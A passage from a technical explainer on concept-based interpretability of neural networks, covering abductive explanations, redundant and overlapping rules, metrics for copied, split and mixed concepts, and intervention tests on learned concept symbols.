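| Coverage-based | Guarantees it for all possible inputs, and no other such explanation covers all the same inputs and more | 15, with two to five literals |
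| Minimal coverage-based | Also contains no smaller coverage-based explanation | 4, with two literals each |
| Preferred coverage-based | Only one is kept from each group with equal coverage | 1, with two literals |

The 15 coverage-based explanations each combine L with one or more of the four gray symbols. They all cover exactly the large gray objects, so coverage can't distinguish between them. Removing unnecessary literals leaves L ∧ G1, L ∧ G2, L ∧ G3 and L ∧ G4. Under the definition, any one of these four can serve as the single representative.

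This is reasonable if the user only wants to know which objects the network classifies as positive. But someone who sees only L ∧ G3 may conclude that the network depends on G3 and not on the other gray symbols.

Coverage can even favor a symbol that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network answers yes if its symbol for red or its symbol for gray is active. The concept set also contains a mixed concept M, which is active on exactly the red and gray objects but isn't used by the network. For a gray object, both "gray" and "M" guarantee a yes. M also covers the red objects, so the coverage criterion keeps M and rejects "gray". It also keeps the rule that the six other colors are all absent, which has the same coverage as M. M correctly describes which objects get a yes, but "gray" produced the answer for this object.

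### The cost of checking an explanation

One counterexample can refute an explanation, but confirming the explanation requires showing that none exists. Checking whether a set of values guarantees a prediction is therefore coNP-complete, as is Takemura and colleagues' check for reasoning shortcuts.

Coverage makes the problem harder because a program also has to consider every rival explanation that would cover more inputs and find an input that refutes each one. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this check is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which puts it in a class that most computer scientists believe is harder still. With n features, finding a coverage-based explanation takes at most n such checks.

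*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies abductive explanations to concepts in image classifiers and notes that the computation needed for its checks grows exponentially with the number of concepts. With 15 yes/no symbols, a program can try all 32,768 patterns. But an encoder like NCB's, with 16 blocks and only ten clusters per block, has 10¹⁶ patterns.

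A faster option is to check only a sample of inputs, such as the training set. With m inputs and n features, finding an abductive explanation takes on the order of mn² steps, and finding a coverage-based one takes m²n². For 2,000 images and 100 features, that is about 20 million steps for an abductive explanation and 40 billion for a coverage-based one. This also works when the classifier is a black box, because the method uses only the classifier's predictions for the sample.

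An explanation that holds in a sample may fail outside it, and two such explanations may then contradict each other. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that recognizes mammals. It might classify a mouse as a mammal "because it milks its young" and an eagle as a non-mammal "because it lays eggs". Both explanations hold in a sample without a platypus, which milks its young and also lays eggs.

Checking rules on only a sample of inputs amounts to assuming that no other inputs can occur. In CLEVR-Hans3, where gray is a confounder for class 1, a program that does this may treat "large cube" and "large gray cube" as interchangeable for that class, although they are not interchangeable in the test images.

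### When rules overlap or are redundant

The explanations so far have each covered a single prediction, but a set of rules for a whole classifier raises similar questions. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) answers them relative to background knowledge, meaning all the domain constraints available to a program. Each rule is a conjunction of literals that predicts a class, and the rules are unordered.

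| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Overlap | At least one possible input satisfies both rules. |
| Negative overlap | Two rules overlap but predict different classes. |
| Redundant rule | Every possible input that satisfies the rule also satisfies another rule for the same class. |
| Locally redundant literal | The other literals in the rule, together with the background knowledge, imply it. |
| Globally redundant literal | The other literals don't imply it, but every input that the rule would gain without it already satisfies another rule for the same class. |

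Siala and colleagues prove that every redundant literal is either locally or globally redundant. Their example uses letters, but it can be translated into CLEVR terms. Suppose there are three rules:

- large ∧ metal → class 1
- large ∧ rubber → class 1
- cube ∧ G1 ∧ G2 → class 2

The background knowledge is that every object is metal or rubber, and that G2 is active whenever G1 is. G2 is locally redundant in the rule for class 2 because G1 implies it. "Metal" is globally redundant in the rule that assigns large metal objects to class 1. Without it, the rule would also cover large objects that aren't metal, but these are rubber, so the other rule for class 1 already covers them. Removing "metal" leaves large → class 1, which makes the rule about large rubber objects redundant too.

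The example also contains a negative overlap, because a large metal cube that activates G1 and G2 satisfies both a rule for class 1 and the rule for class 2. Choosing between the classes would require a further convention, such as a vote.

The absorption law simplified "gray and (red or gray)" without background knowledge, but detecting most redundancy between concept symbols requires it. In L ∧ G1 ∧ G2 ∧ G3 ∧ G4, no literal is redundant by logic alone. If we also know that the gray symbols G1 to G4 always agree, each of them is locally redundant as long as another remains. Siala and colleagues note that removing redundant parts in a different order can lead to a different set of rules. Here, the order determines which gray symbol is left, so there are four possible results.

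Redundancy and overlap also determine whether an abductive explanation can be read directly from a rule. If an input satisfies a rule that has no negative overlap with any other, the rule's literals guarantee the prediction. If the rule set also has no redundant literals, the rule's literals form an abductive explanation. This assumes that every input satisfies some rule. Otherwise, a default class may supply the same prediction for inputs that the rule doesn't cover. With negative overlap, the rule alone no longer guarantees the prediction, and finding an abductive explanation may require a long search.

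### Literals that the other literals imply

Cropper and Cerna (2025) describe a similar notion in inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge. In *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules*, they call a rule "reducible" if one of its literals follows from the others and the background knowledge. For example, a rule that requires a number to be odd and to be an integer is reducible, because every odd number is an integer. Adding literals to a reducible rule leaves it reducible, so a program that finds such a pair can ignore every longer rule that contains both.

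They distinguish this from an "indiscriminate" rule, in which a literal excludes none of the negative examples (the training examples the rule should not cover). Suppose a rule requires a number to be odd and less than 10, and the negative examples are 1, 2 and 3. The literal "less than 10" excludes none of them, so it is redundant on these data. But it isn't redundant in general, since it excludes odd numbers such as 11.

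The same applies to the large gray cubes in the NCB experiment. Large ∧ gray and large ∧ cube each separate them from the other two classes, so a program could shorten large ∧ gray ∧ cube to either one. But the two shorter rules give different results for a large gray sphere and for a large red cube. Unlike L ∧ G1 and L ∧ G2, they are equivalent only because the data contain no such objects.

Someone still has to find out which implications hold between learned symbols. NCB guarantees that each object activates exactly one symbol per block, so a program can list those constraints in advance. But it can't list implications between blocks in advance, such as "every object that activates C4 also activates H5".

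*Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2026) presents a program that finds such relationships in a list of known facts before it uses any training examples. In some experiments, ten seconds of this preprocessing reduced learning time from over ten hours to two seconds. But the program treats anything missing from the list as false. If the list contains the symbols of 1,000 images, a single exception in the next image could refute an implication the program found.

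### Redundancy in the rules of common programs

Siala and colleagues turned each of these questions into a formula that a standard logic solver can check. Finding negative overlaps takes one check for each pair of rules that predict different classes. Testing a rule for redundancy takes one check, and testing a literal takes up to two. A single check can be slow in the worst case, but in their experiments the search for redundant rules often took a few seconds. Testing every literal took much longer, averaging 94 seconds for scikit-learn classification trees and almost 15 minutes for scikit-learn regression trees, which predict numbers. Of the 736 rule sets, 57 exceeded the one-hour limit.

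One study treated each path through a decision tree as a rule. Since every input follows exactly one path, these rules can't overlap, but their literals can still be redundant. All 175 scikit-learn classification trees that finished within the limit had at least one globally redundant literal, and on average 33% of their literals were globally redundant. This can happen when a tree splits objects by material, such as metal or rubber, and then predicts the same class on both sides. Most trees from another program, which searches for the optimal tree, also had globally redundant literals, but on average only 10% of the literals in those trees were globally redundant.

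The programs that learn separate rules had few redundant literals but many negative overlaps. In rule sets from a program called Orange, about half of all pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped, compared with 99% for Boomer. Boomer's rules overlap by design, because it adds up the contributions of many overlapping rules to improve its accuracy. As a result, readers can learn little about the final prediction from a single Boomer rule.

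The results for Anchors are more relevant to neural networks. Anchors explains a single prediction of any classifier with a short rule, and inputs that satisfy the rule should almost always get the same prediction. Siala and colleagues generated these rules for many predictions. For neural networks, between 0.5% and 3.6% of the pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped, depending on the dataset. If an input satisfies both rules in such a pair, at least one rule must be wrong about it, since the network gives each input only one label.

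These figures depend on the background knowledge, which covered only relationships between values of the same feature. For example, it ruled out a length that is both 17 and greater than 30. It did not include facts such as "only women can be pregnant", so some of the overlaps may involve inputs that never occur. With more background knowledge, the programs would have fewer negative overlaps and probably more redundant literals.

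### What equivalence leaves open

Negative overlap means that at least one rule is wrong. Equivalent rules are harder to choose between, because all of them can be correct. For example, suppose three networks receive L and the four gray symbols. The first requires L and at least three gray symbols, as before. The second requires only L and G1, and the third only L and G4. The table shows their outputs when L is active.

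| Active gray symbols | At least three | Only G1 matters | Only G4 matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | yes | yes | yes |
| None | no | no | no |
| Only G1 | no | yes | no |
| G2, G3 and G4 | yes | no | yes |

If the gray symbols always agree, only the patterns in the top two rows can occur, and the three networks give the same answers on those patterns. With this constraint, they also have the same four abductive explanations for a large gray object, L ∧ G1 to L ∧ G4. The explanations match because Gorji and Rubin require two classifiers that agree on all possible inputs to have the same explanations.

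Without the constraint, the network that uses only G1 has L ∧ G1 as its sole explanation, and the one that uses only G4 has L ∧ G4. Taking constraints into account shortens explanations but removes the information that would show which symbols a network depends on. Recovering that information requires knowing how the network responds to patterns that no ordinary object produces.

The difference can matter if a symbol stops working. Suppose new lighting makes G1 inactive on gray objects while the other three symbols still work. The network that relies on G1 would then miss every large gray object, but the other two networks would give the same answers as before. No logical comparison of the three networks' answers could have distinguished them before the lighting changed.

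## How can redundancy and overlap in a concept set be measured?

Suppose a program has learned ten concept symbols from 800 objects, 100 in each of CLEVR's eight colors:

- G1 and G2 are both active on all 100 gray objects and on nothing else.
- P1 is active on 55 of the purple objects, and P2 on the other 45.
- M is active on all 100 red objects and all 100 gray ones.
- Each of the other five colors has one symbol that is active on exactly the objects of that color.

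This concept set has one pair of copies, one split concept and one mixed concept. A measure that detects one of these faults can give a perfect score despite another, so the choice of measure depends on the fault to be detected.

### Copies

Copies are active on nearly the same inputs, so the simplest way to find them is to count. The Jaccard overlap of two symbols A and B is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

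the number of objects that activate both, divided by the number that activate at least one. It is the same ratio as the IoU of a neuron and a label.

| Pair | Objects that activate both | Objects that activate at least one | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 and G2 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| P1 and P2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| P1 and G1 | 0 | 155 | 0 |
| M and G1 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

Counting how often two concepts activate together detects the copies but not the concept split between P1 and P2. That pair has a count of 0, the same as P1 and G1, which stand for different colors.

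Values in between are harder to interpret. If half of all objects are large and, independently, half are rubber, then a quarter are both and three quarters are at least one of the two, so the two concepts have an overlap of 1/3 by chance. The 0.5 for M and G1 is not far above that, even though every object that activates G1 also activates M.

Comparing symbols in pairs can also miss redundancy that involves three of them. Suppose the set had an eleventh symbol R, active on exactly the red objects. M would then be equivalent to R ∨ G1, so removing it would lose no information, yet its overlap with R and with G1 would be only 0.5 each. This redundancy can be detected from the rank of the activation table, which has one row per object and one column per symbol. The rank is the number of columns left after removing, one at a time, any column that is a weighted sum of the other remaining columns.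 The original ten symbols have rank 9 because G2 repeats G1. Adding R leaves the rank at 9, so two of the eleven symbols are superfluous.

Copies occur in trained networks. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) studied a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. For each neuron, Xuanyuan and colleagues searched for the logical formula that best matched its activations, as Mu and Andreas had done for images. At least three neurons detected NO₂, a group of atoms linked to mutations, though their formulas differed slightly. Xuanyuan and colleagues attribute the repetition to the lack of an explicit training constraint that makes neurons differ. They also note that neurons with similar concepts can have very different activation strengths, which a Jaccard overlap computed after thresholding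 would not show.

### Split concepts

Recognizing that P1 and P2 belong together requires knowing what the objects that activate them have in common. If the objects have human labels, precision and recall show this. A symbol's precision for a property is the share of the objects activating the symbol that have the property. Its recall is the share of the objects with the property that activate the symbol.

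| Symbol | Property | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | gray | 1 | 1 |
| G2 | gray | 1 | 1 |
| P1 | purple | 1 | 0.55 |
| P2 | purple | 1 | 0.45 |
| M | gray | 0.5 | 1 |
| M | red | 0.5 | 1 |

P1 and P2 have perfect precision but low recall, and their recalls add up to 1, which is typical of a split concept. The recalls of the two copies, by contrast, add up to 2.

The DCI framework, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, summarizes such patterns for a whole concept set. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One trains a simple classifier to predict each property from all the symbols, and records how much weight it gives to each symbol. Informativeness is the accuracy of these classifiers. The weights form a table P, in which Pᵢⱼ is the relative importance of symbol i for predicting property j. With D symbols and K properties, the other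 two scores are

disentanglement of symbol i: Dᵢ = 1 − H_K(Pᵢ·)

completeness of property j: Cⱼ = 1 − H_D(P·ⱼ),

where Pᵢ· is the row for symbol i and P·ⱼ the column for property j, each rescaled to add up to 1. H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the importance is spread. Its subscript is the base of the logarithm, which makes the maximum 1. Disentanglement is 1 if a symbol helps to predict only one property, and completeness is 1 if only one symbol is needed to predict a property.

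A classifier for purple needs both P1 and P2. If it gives them equal weight, the completeness of purple is 1 − log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.70. The completeness of gray depends on training. A classifier that happens to use only G1 gives gray a completeness of 1, and one that divides the weight equally between G1 and G2 gives it 0.70, the same as purple. Completeness is therefore reliably lower for split concepts but only sometimes lower for copies, and a low value doesn't distinguish the two.

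*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) applies these scores to GRACE, a method for describing an image or video as a weighted mix of words from a fixed vocabulary. The researchers trained classifiers to predict 25 everyday scenarios, such as cooking, from the word weights. GRACE scored 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.94 for completeness, compared with 0.09 and 0.18 for an older method called SpLiCE. But SpLiCE's weights predicted the scenarios better, with a mean average precision of 86% against 73%. SpLiCE's low disentanglement isn't necessarily a fault in its concepts, because a single concept such as "knife" can be useful for recognizing both cooking and woodwork.

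### Finding repeated meanings without labels

Learned symbols often have no labels to compare them with. SemanticLens, a method from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, compares the images that activate each neuron instead:

1. Collect the images that activate the neuron most, typically 30, and crop each to the part that matters for the activation.
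2. Encode the crops with a separate model such as CLIP, which gives similar encodings to images with similar content.
3. Average the encodings to get one vector ϑₖ for neuron k.
4. Find each neuron's most similar other neuron, and average these similarities over all m neurons.

The result is the redundancy score

I_red = (1/m) Σₖ max_{j≠k} cos(ϑₖ, ϑⱼ),

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

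The same calculation works for concept symbols. Suppose for simplicity that the encodings of different colors are at right angles. G1 and G2 have a similarity of 1, and so do P1 and P2, although no object activates both purple symbols. If half of M's images are red and half are gray, its vector lies midway between the two colors and has a similarity of 0.71 to G1. The other five symbols contribute 0, so the redundancy score is (4 + 0.71)/10 ≈ 0.47. With one exact symbol per color, it would be 0. Real encodings of a red cube and a gray cube would be fairly similar, so even a good concept set would score well above 0. The score is therefore mainly useful for comparing networks.

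When this similarity is near 1, a Jaccard overlap near 1 suggests copies, while an overlap of 0 suggests a split concept.

Dreyer and colleagues warn that neurons with similar meanings can have different functions. Their example is a network with one neuron for zebra stripes and another for the stripes of a fish. The two respond to similar patterns, but merging them could make it harder for the network to tell the animals apart. They also found more redundancy in larger and wider networks. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, increased redundancy in one network. This makes sense, since a network with a backup for each unit is less affected when one is switched off.

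When the concepts are words, one can compare the words themselves. Peirone and colleagues grouped a vocabulary of 15,000 concepts into 120 clusters by the similarity of their text encodings. One cluster contained "kitchen", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry", and another "staring", "gazing" and "observing". They then took the 25 concepts that GRACE activated most for each class of images and counted how many clusters they came from. The median was 16. It fell to 9 when they removed GRACE's calibration module, a small network that reduces the scores of concepts less relevant to an image. Without this module, an image that matches one word also tends to match its synonyms.

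Peirone and colleagues regard 16 clusters as a sign of relatively low redundancy. Drawing 25 concepts at random from 120 equally large clusters would cover about 23 clusters, but the concepts for a single class should be more closely related than random ones. Clusters this broad also group distinct concepts together, which overstates redundancy. For example, "glass door" and "old window" were in the same cluster, and "red" and "gray" might well be too.

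Peirone and colleagues also estimated how many words a vocabulary needs, using singular value decomposition, which in effect computes a rank that tolerates small differences. Let s₁, s₂, … be the singular values of the table of text encodings, from largest to smallest. They kept k words, where k is the smallest number for which

(s₁² + … + sₖ²) / (sum of all sᵢ²) ≥ τ,

and they chose the words one at a time, always taking the one that added most to those already chosen. With τ = 0.9, this reduced a vocabulary of 2,139 words to 343.

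In the color example, the rank differs between activations and meanings. The table of activations has rank 9 because only G2 can be computed from the other symbols. Replacing each symbol's activations with its SemanticLens vector lowers the rank to 8, because P1 and P2 then also share a vector.

### Mixed concepts

Neither kind of rank shows that anything is wrong with M, which adds information about red that no other symbol contains. Its fault is that it doesn't say which of two colors an object has. Its precision of 0.5 for gray shows this, and so does the entropy of the color once M is known to be active:

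−½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit.

Without any symbols, the uncertainty about the color is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If G1, P1 or P2 is active, no uncertainty remains.

Disentanglement, which should also detect M, can be misleading here. If the concept set had no gray symbols, the classifiers for red and gray would both have to rely on M, and its disentanglement would be 1 − log₈ 2 ≈ 0.67. With G1 available, the classifier for gray no longer needs M, and the classifier for red can use M ∧ ¬G1. M then helps to predict only red, so its disentanglement is 1. G1 helps to predict both colors, and if it is equally important for both, its disentanglement is about 0.67, which makes the exact concept G1 appear less pure than the mixed concept M.

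Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, which is that a concept's continuous score, before thresholding, can contain information about other concepts. They created an extreme example with five yes/no concepts. In the pure version, a concept's score was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was active and between 0 and 0.05 if it wasn't. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 intervals, one for each combination of the other four concepts. A single concept's score then revealed the values of all five, yet measured disentanglement fell only from 99.99% to 99.50%.

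They propose two scores that did distinguish the versions. The oracle impurity score starts with a table π(ĉ, c), where ĉ are the learned concepts and c the true ones. Its entry in row i and column j is the AUC of a small network trained to predict true concept j from learned concept i alone, so 0.5 means no information and 1 a perfect prediction. A second table, π(c, c), does the same with the true concepts as inputs, because even true concepts can provide information about each other. For k concepts, the score is

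OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖_F,

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is 0 if each learned concept reveals exactly as much as the true one. In the example with five concepts, the score rose from 4.7% for the pure version to 22.6% for the impure one.

This formula requires exactly one learned concept for each true one. If M stands for red, G1 for gray and P1 for purple, and each other color has its own symbol, the score for the 800 objects is 0.12. If only M were flawed, the score would be 0.10, mostly because M predicts gray with an AUC of 0.93, while true red predicts it with an AUC of only 0.57. If only P1 were flawed, the score would be 0.06. P1 contains no extra information, but it misses 45 purple objects, and the formula counts missing information as well as surplus. G2 and P2 have no place in the table, so the score can't reflect the duplication.

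The second score, the niche impurity score, detects information spread over several concepts. The niche of a true concept j contains every learned concept whose correlation with j, ignoring the sign, is above a threshold β. The niche impurity NIⱼ(β) is the AUC of a classifier that predicts concept j from the learned concepts outside the niche. The score averages this over all concepts and thresholds:

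NIS = ∫₀¹ (1/k) Σⱼ NIⱼ(β) dβ.

A value of 0.5 means the concepts outside the niche contain no information about j. In the example with five concepts, the score was 66% for the pure version and 72% for the impure one.

The niche score can be high even for a perfect concept set when a property, such as color, has mutually exclusive values. Suppose a set has eight symbols, one per color, and each is always correct. If the seven symbols for the other colors are inactive, the object must be gray, so those seven predict gray perfectly. A classifier that makes full use of them would give this set a niche score above 0.9. The oracle score avoids this problem by subtracting how well the true concepts predict each other.

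SemanticLens includes a score for mixed concepts that needs no labels. It divides the encodings of a neuron's top images into two clusters and computes 1 minus the cosine between the two cluster averages. If the encodings of different colors are at right angles, M would score 1 and G1 would score 0. But if a neuron responds to both colors but slightly more strongly to red, its top 30 images may all be red. The score would then be close to 0, and a person looking at the same images would probably also describe the neuron as "red".

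### Do the scores match what a network does?

Some researchers have compared these scores with a network's behavior, usually by replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones. If the final step of the network relies only on what the concepts are supposed to mean, this correction should improve the predicted labels or leave them unchanged. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared two concept bottleneck models with similar accuracy. One limited each concept prediction to between 0 and 1, and the other allowed any number. Correcting randomly chosen concepts raised the first model's label accuracy and lowered the second's. The second model also had higher oracle and niche scores.

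In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically. They measured a model's label accuracy after correcting all its predicted concepts, then subtracted this from the accuracy of a final step trained on true concepts. Two of their models predicted both concepts and labels with 100% accuracy, but the gap was 0 for one and 67 percentage points for the other.

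They propose two scores of their own, both based on mutual information I, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. For a label y they are

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

CTL is the additional information that a learned concept contains about the label, and ICL is the additional information that two learned concepts contain about each other. Suppose again that M stands for red and G1 for gray, and that all red and gray objects belong to class 1. M determines whether an object is in class 1, but true red provides only 36% of that information, so M's CTL is 0.64. The ICL of M and G1 is 0.39.

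The table shows how closely three of the scores correlated with the accuracy gap, for two of the eight datasets and for all eight.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Range over all eight | 0.49 to 0.84 | 0.41 to 0.86 | −0.06 to 0.82 |

CTL outperformed the oracle score on all eight datasets, but ICL had a slightly lower correlation than the oracle score on three of them, although Parisini and colleagues conclude that both of their scores outperform it on every dataset. They also found that the oracle score was well above 0 for models that cannot leak information because they learn the concepts separately and pass on only zeros and ones. One reason may be that the score also counts missing information, as it did for P1. The niche score was very high for these models and tended to fall as leakage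 increased, when it should rise. Both impurity scores are still used, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

Even a reliable impurity score compares concepts only with each other. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) examines whether a model predicts each concept from the part of the input where the concept is found. Some of its models relied heavily on other parts, but neither impurity score distinguished them from models that didn't. For example, a model could predict an object's color partly from the object next to it, and its concept predictions would still look pure as long as the two occur together in the data.

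The evidence for the label-free measures is more limited. Dreyer and colleagues asked over 200 people to judge the images for selected neurons. Their answers correlated above 0.74 with the scores for similarity and for mixed concepts, which shows that the scores match human perception but not that they reflect how the network uses the neurons. In a separate test on a skin cancer classifier, they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer because these responded to irrelevant features such as rulers, plasters and reddish skin. Adding a red tint to images still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma samples by more than 20%, probably because other neurons carried the same information but had not been recognized as similar.

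Peirone and colleagues measured how well GRACE's weights matched human judgments of whether two videos are similar, using the full vocabulary and shortened versions of it. The correlation was 0.56 with all 2,139 words, 0.51 with 343 and 0.42 with 79. Most of the words were therefore nearly redundant for this task.

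## How can one test which concept the network uses?

In the rule for large gray cubes, K5 stands for "large", H5 for "red or gray", and C4, O13 and P6 for "gray". The classifier may need H5, use it as a substitute for the other three, or ignore it. Finding out which requires changing some symbols or some property of the image, holding the rest fixed, and running the classifier again.

### Why attribution can't settle it

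Integrated gradients, the method behind the rule, raises all of an object's active symbols from 0 to 1 together, so when H5 is at 0.5, C4, O13 and P6 are too. The path never includes the case where H5 is on and the other three are off, which a large red object may produce.

Networks that treat red objects differently can therefore get the same scores. If H5 and C4 are the only symbols, each gets a score of ½ for a gray object whether the classifier needs both or only one, as in the earlier example with a and b. But a red object activates H5 and not C4, so the classifier accepts it only if one symbol is enough.

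Heat maps have a similar weakness, because they can show which pixels a network uses without showing whether it uses their color or their shape. Stammer and colleagues describe a network trained on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own color. It labeled all the training images correctly, but only 23% of the test images, where the colors no longer matched the digits. When a zero had the color of the training nines, the network labeled it a nine because of its color, but the heat map marked the pixels of the zero.

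### Three tests for "red or gray"

Take a large gray cube that the classifier puts in class 1. Three tests can show what H5 contributes:

1. Switch H5 off and leave C4, O13 and P6 on.
2. Switch C4, O13 and P6 off and leave H5 on.
3. Show the classifier images of large red objects.

If the label changes in the first test, the classifier needs H5 even when three other symbols indicate gray. If the label stays the same, the classifier doesn't need H5 for this object, but it might still rely on H5 when another gray symbol is missing.

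If the object stays in class 1 in the second test, either H5 is enough without the other three symbols or color makes no difference. Switching off all four symbols distinguishes these possibilities.

The third test most directly addresses the "or" in "red or gray". If large red objects go to class 1, "red or gray" may describe both the classifier's behavior and the cluster. But the classifier has to put a large red cube in one of only three classes, and class 1 might be the closest match for any large cube. Large green cubes provide a comparison. If the classifier puts large red cubes in class 1 but not large green ones, H5 is a likely reason.

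The table applies these tests to six imaginary networks. All six networks require K5. A large red object activates H5 but none of the plain gray symbols. "Yes" means that the network answers "class 1".

| Besides K5, the network requires | H5 off | C4, O13 and P6 off | All four off | Large red object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5 | no | yes | no | yes |
| C4 | yes | no | no | no |
| Any one of the four | yes | yes | no | yes |
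| At least three of the four | yes | no | no | no |
| All four | no | no | no | no |
| Nothing else | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These tests can't distinguish a network that requires C4 from one that requires at least three of the four concepts. Switching off C4 alone would distinguish them, because only the network that requires C4 would then change its classification.

For these six networks, showing a red object has the same effect as switching off C4, O13 and P6. A real network might react differently, because a red object also activates other symbols in blocks C, O and P, and these may count against class 1.

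### When one copy covers for another

Testing symbols one at a time can wrongly suggest that none of them matters. If a network accepts any one of the four gray symbols (H5, C4, O13 and P6), switching off just one changes nothing, so the network appears to ignore color. Only switching off all four together shows that it uses color.

The group also has to be complete. If someone finds and switches off only three of the gray symbols, this network still outputs "class 1" because of the fourth. This is probably also why a red tint still affected the skin cancer classifier of Dreyer and colleagues.

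One can use overlap counts to guess which symbols belong together. Since an object activates only 16 symbols in NCB, a program could also try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways of switching them on and off. Trying every combination is impossible for a network layer with hundreds of filters.

In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) switched off groups of filters inside convolutional networks. Their method, CoReX, estimates how much each filter in the last convolutional layer contributes to the output. A program then uses the most relevant filters as concepts in rules. These rules can also describe positions, such as "the spout is right of the handle" for a teapot.

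To test the rules, Finzel and colleagues masked concepts by setting their filters to zero. In one condition they masked only low-relevance filters, and in the other they also masked every filter that appeared in the rules. The table compares the networks' F1 scores in the two conditions.

| Task | Fidelity of the rules | Rule filters masked | F1 without irrelevant filters | F1 without rule filters as well |
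|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or scrambled faces, training images | 98.6% | 44 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Normal or scrambled faces, test images | 99.8% | 31 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Female or male faces, test images | 99.8% | 10 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Teapot or vase, training images | 99.7% | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Healthy or cancerous tissue, test images | 99.8% | 7 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The rules had high fidelity in every task, but masking their filters had very different effects across tasks. For scrambled faces, whose eyes, nose and mouth are in the wrong places, the network clearly depended on at least some of the filters. For teapots and tissue, it performed just as well without any of them. So a rule can agree with a network on nearly every image even when the network doesn't need any of the rule's concepts.

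Finzel and colleagues conclude that the other relevant concepts usually can't fully compensate for the masked ones, though they may do so in the teapot and tissue tasks. They regard the results as strong support for their rules. This seems fair for the scrambled faces, but even there the size of the drop is hard to interpret, because masking 44 other relevant filters might also cause a large drop. Masking the same number of relevant filters that don't appear in the rules would show how much the choice of filters matters.

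### Combinations that no image produces

Switching off a whole group avoids the problem with copies but can create another. In NCB, every object activates exactly one symbol in each block. If someone sets C4 to zero without replacing it, the classifier receives an object with an empty block C, which never occurred in training, so its answer may be meaningless.

Two classifiers that give the same scores on every image can still score an object differently if it has no active color symbol. For example, one might add 2 to the score for class 1 if C4 is active, while the other starts with 2 and subtracts 2 if any other symbol in block C is active. Both give a gray object 2 points and an object of any other color 0, because exactly one symbol in the block is always active. But if C4 is switched off and the block left empty, the first gives 0 points and the second still gives 2, so the test would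 suggest that only the first uses color.

Replacing C4 with C7, the symbol for blue, would lower the score to 0 in both. But block C would then encode blue while blocks O and P still encode gray, another combination that no training image contained. Replacing the symbols in every block that carries color with those of a real blue object would avoid this, but the test would no longer show which gray symbol matters.

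This conflict is unavoidable with exact copies, because no ordinary object separates them. H5 is easier to test because it is only an approximate copy. If red objects activate H5 without activating C4, O13 or P6, then large red objects are a better test of H5 than an artificial pattern of symbols.

Impossible combinations can also distort estimates of how strongly a concept affects a classifier. These estimates average over many combinations of concepts, and they often treat the concepts as independent for simplicity. If four copies of a concept are each active on one object in eight, independence implies that all four are active together on only one object in 4,096. The copies are actually always active together, on one object in eight, so nearly all the combinations in which any copy is active would be impossible.

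In *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021) estimate from the data how often each combination of concepts occurs, instead of assuming that the concepts are independent. In their experiment on handwritten digits, assuming independence sometimes led to high estimates of influence for concepts that changed few predictions when switched on or off. Estimates based on the observed combinations matched the effects of switching more closely.

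### Changing the picture instead of the symbols

Changing the picture itself and classifying it again also makes impossible combinations less likely. *Neural Concept Binder* describes a step towards this, in which a user takes an object's encoding and replaces one block with the same block from a typical member of another cluster. The decoder then draws the new object. In one example, replacing block 2 with encodings from other shape clusters changed the object's shape, but replacing it with another encoding from the same cluster did not. This is good evidence that block 2 encodes shape.

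The same procedure could show how H5 came to cover two colors. One could take the encoding of a gray cube, replace its block H with block H from a red object that also activates H5, and decode the result. If the cube in the new picture looks redder, block H distinguishes the two colors and the clustering discarded the difference. If the cube stays gray, the decoder probably gets the color from other blocks.

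But the classifier receives H5 both before and after the swap. Decoding shows what a block contributes to a picture, not whether the classifier uses the symbol. Testing the classifier requires encoding the new picture again and checking whether the label changes.

Tran and colleagues test how changing a concept affects the classifier's answer. They train a model that describes each image with a few on/off variables and some continuous ones, such as stroke length or the slant of a letter. Their program flips one on/off variable, draws the resulting image and gives it to the classifier.

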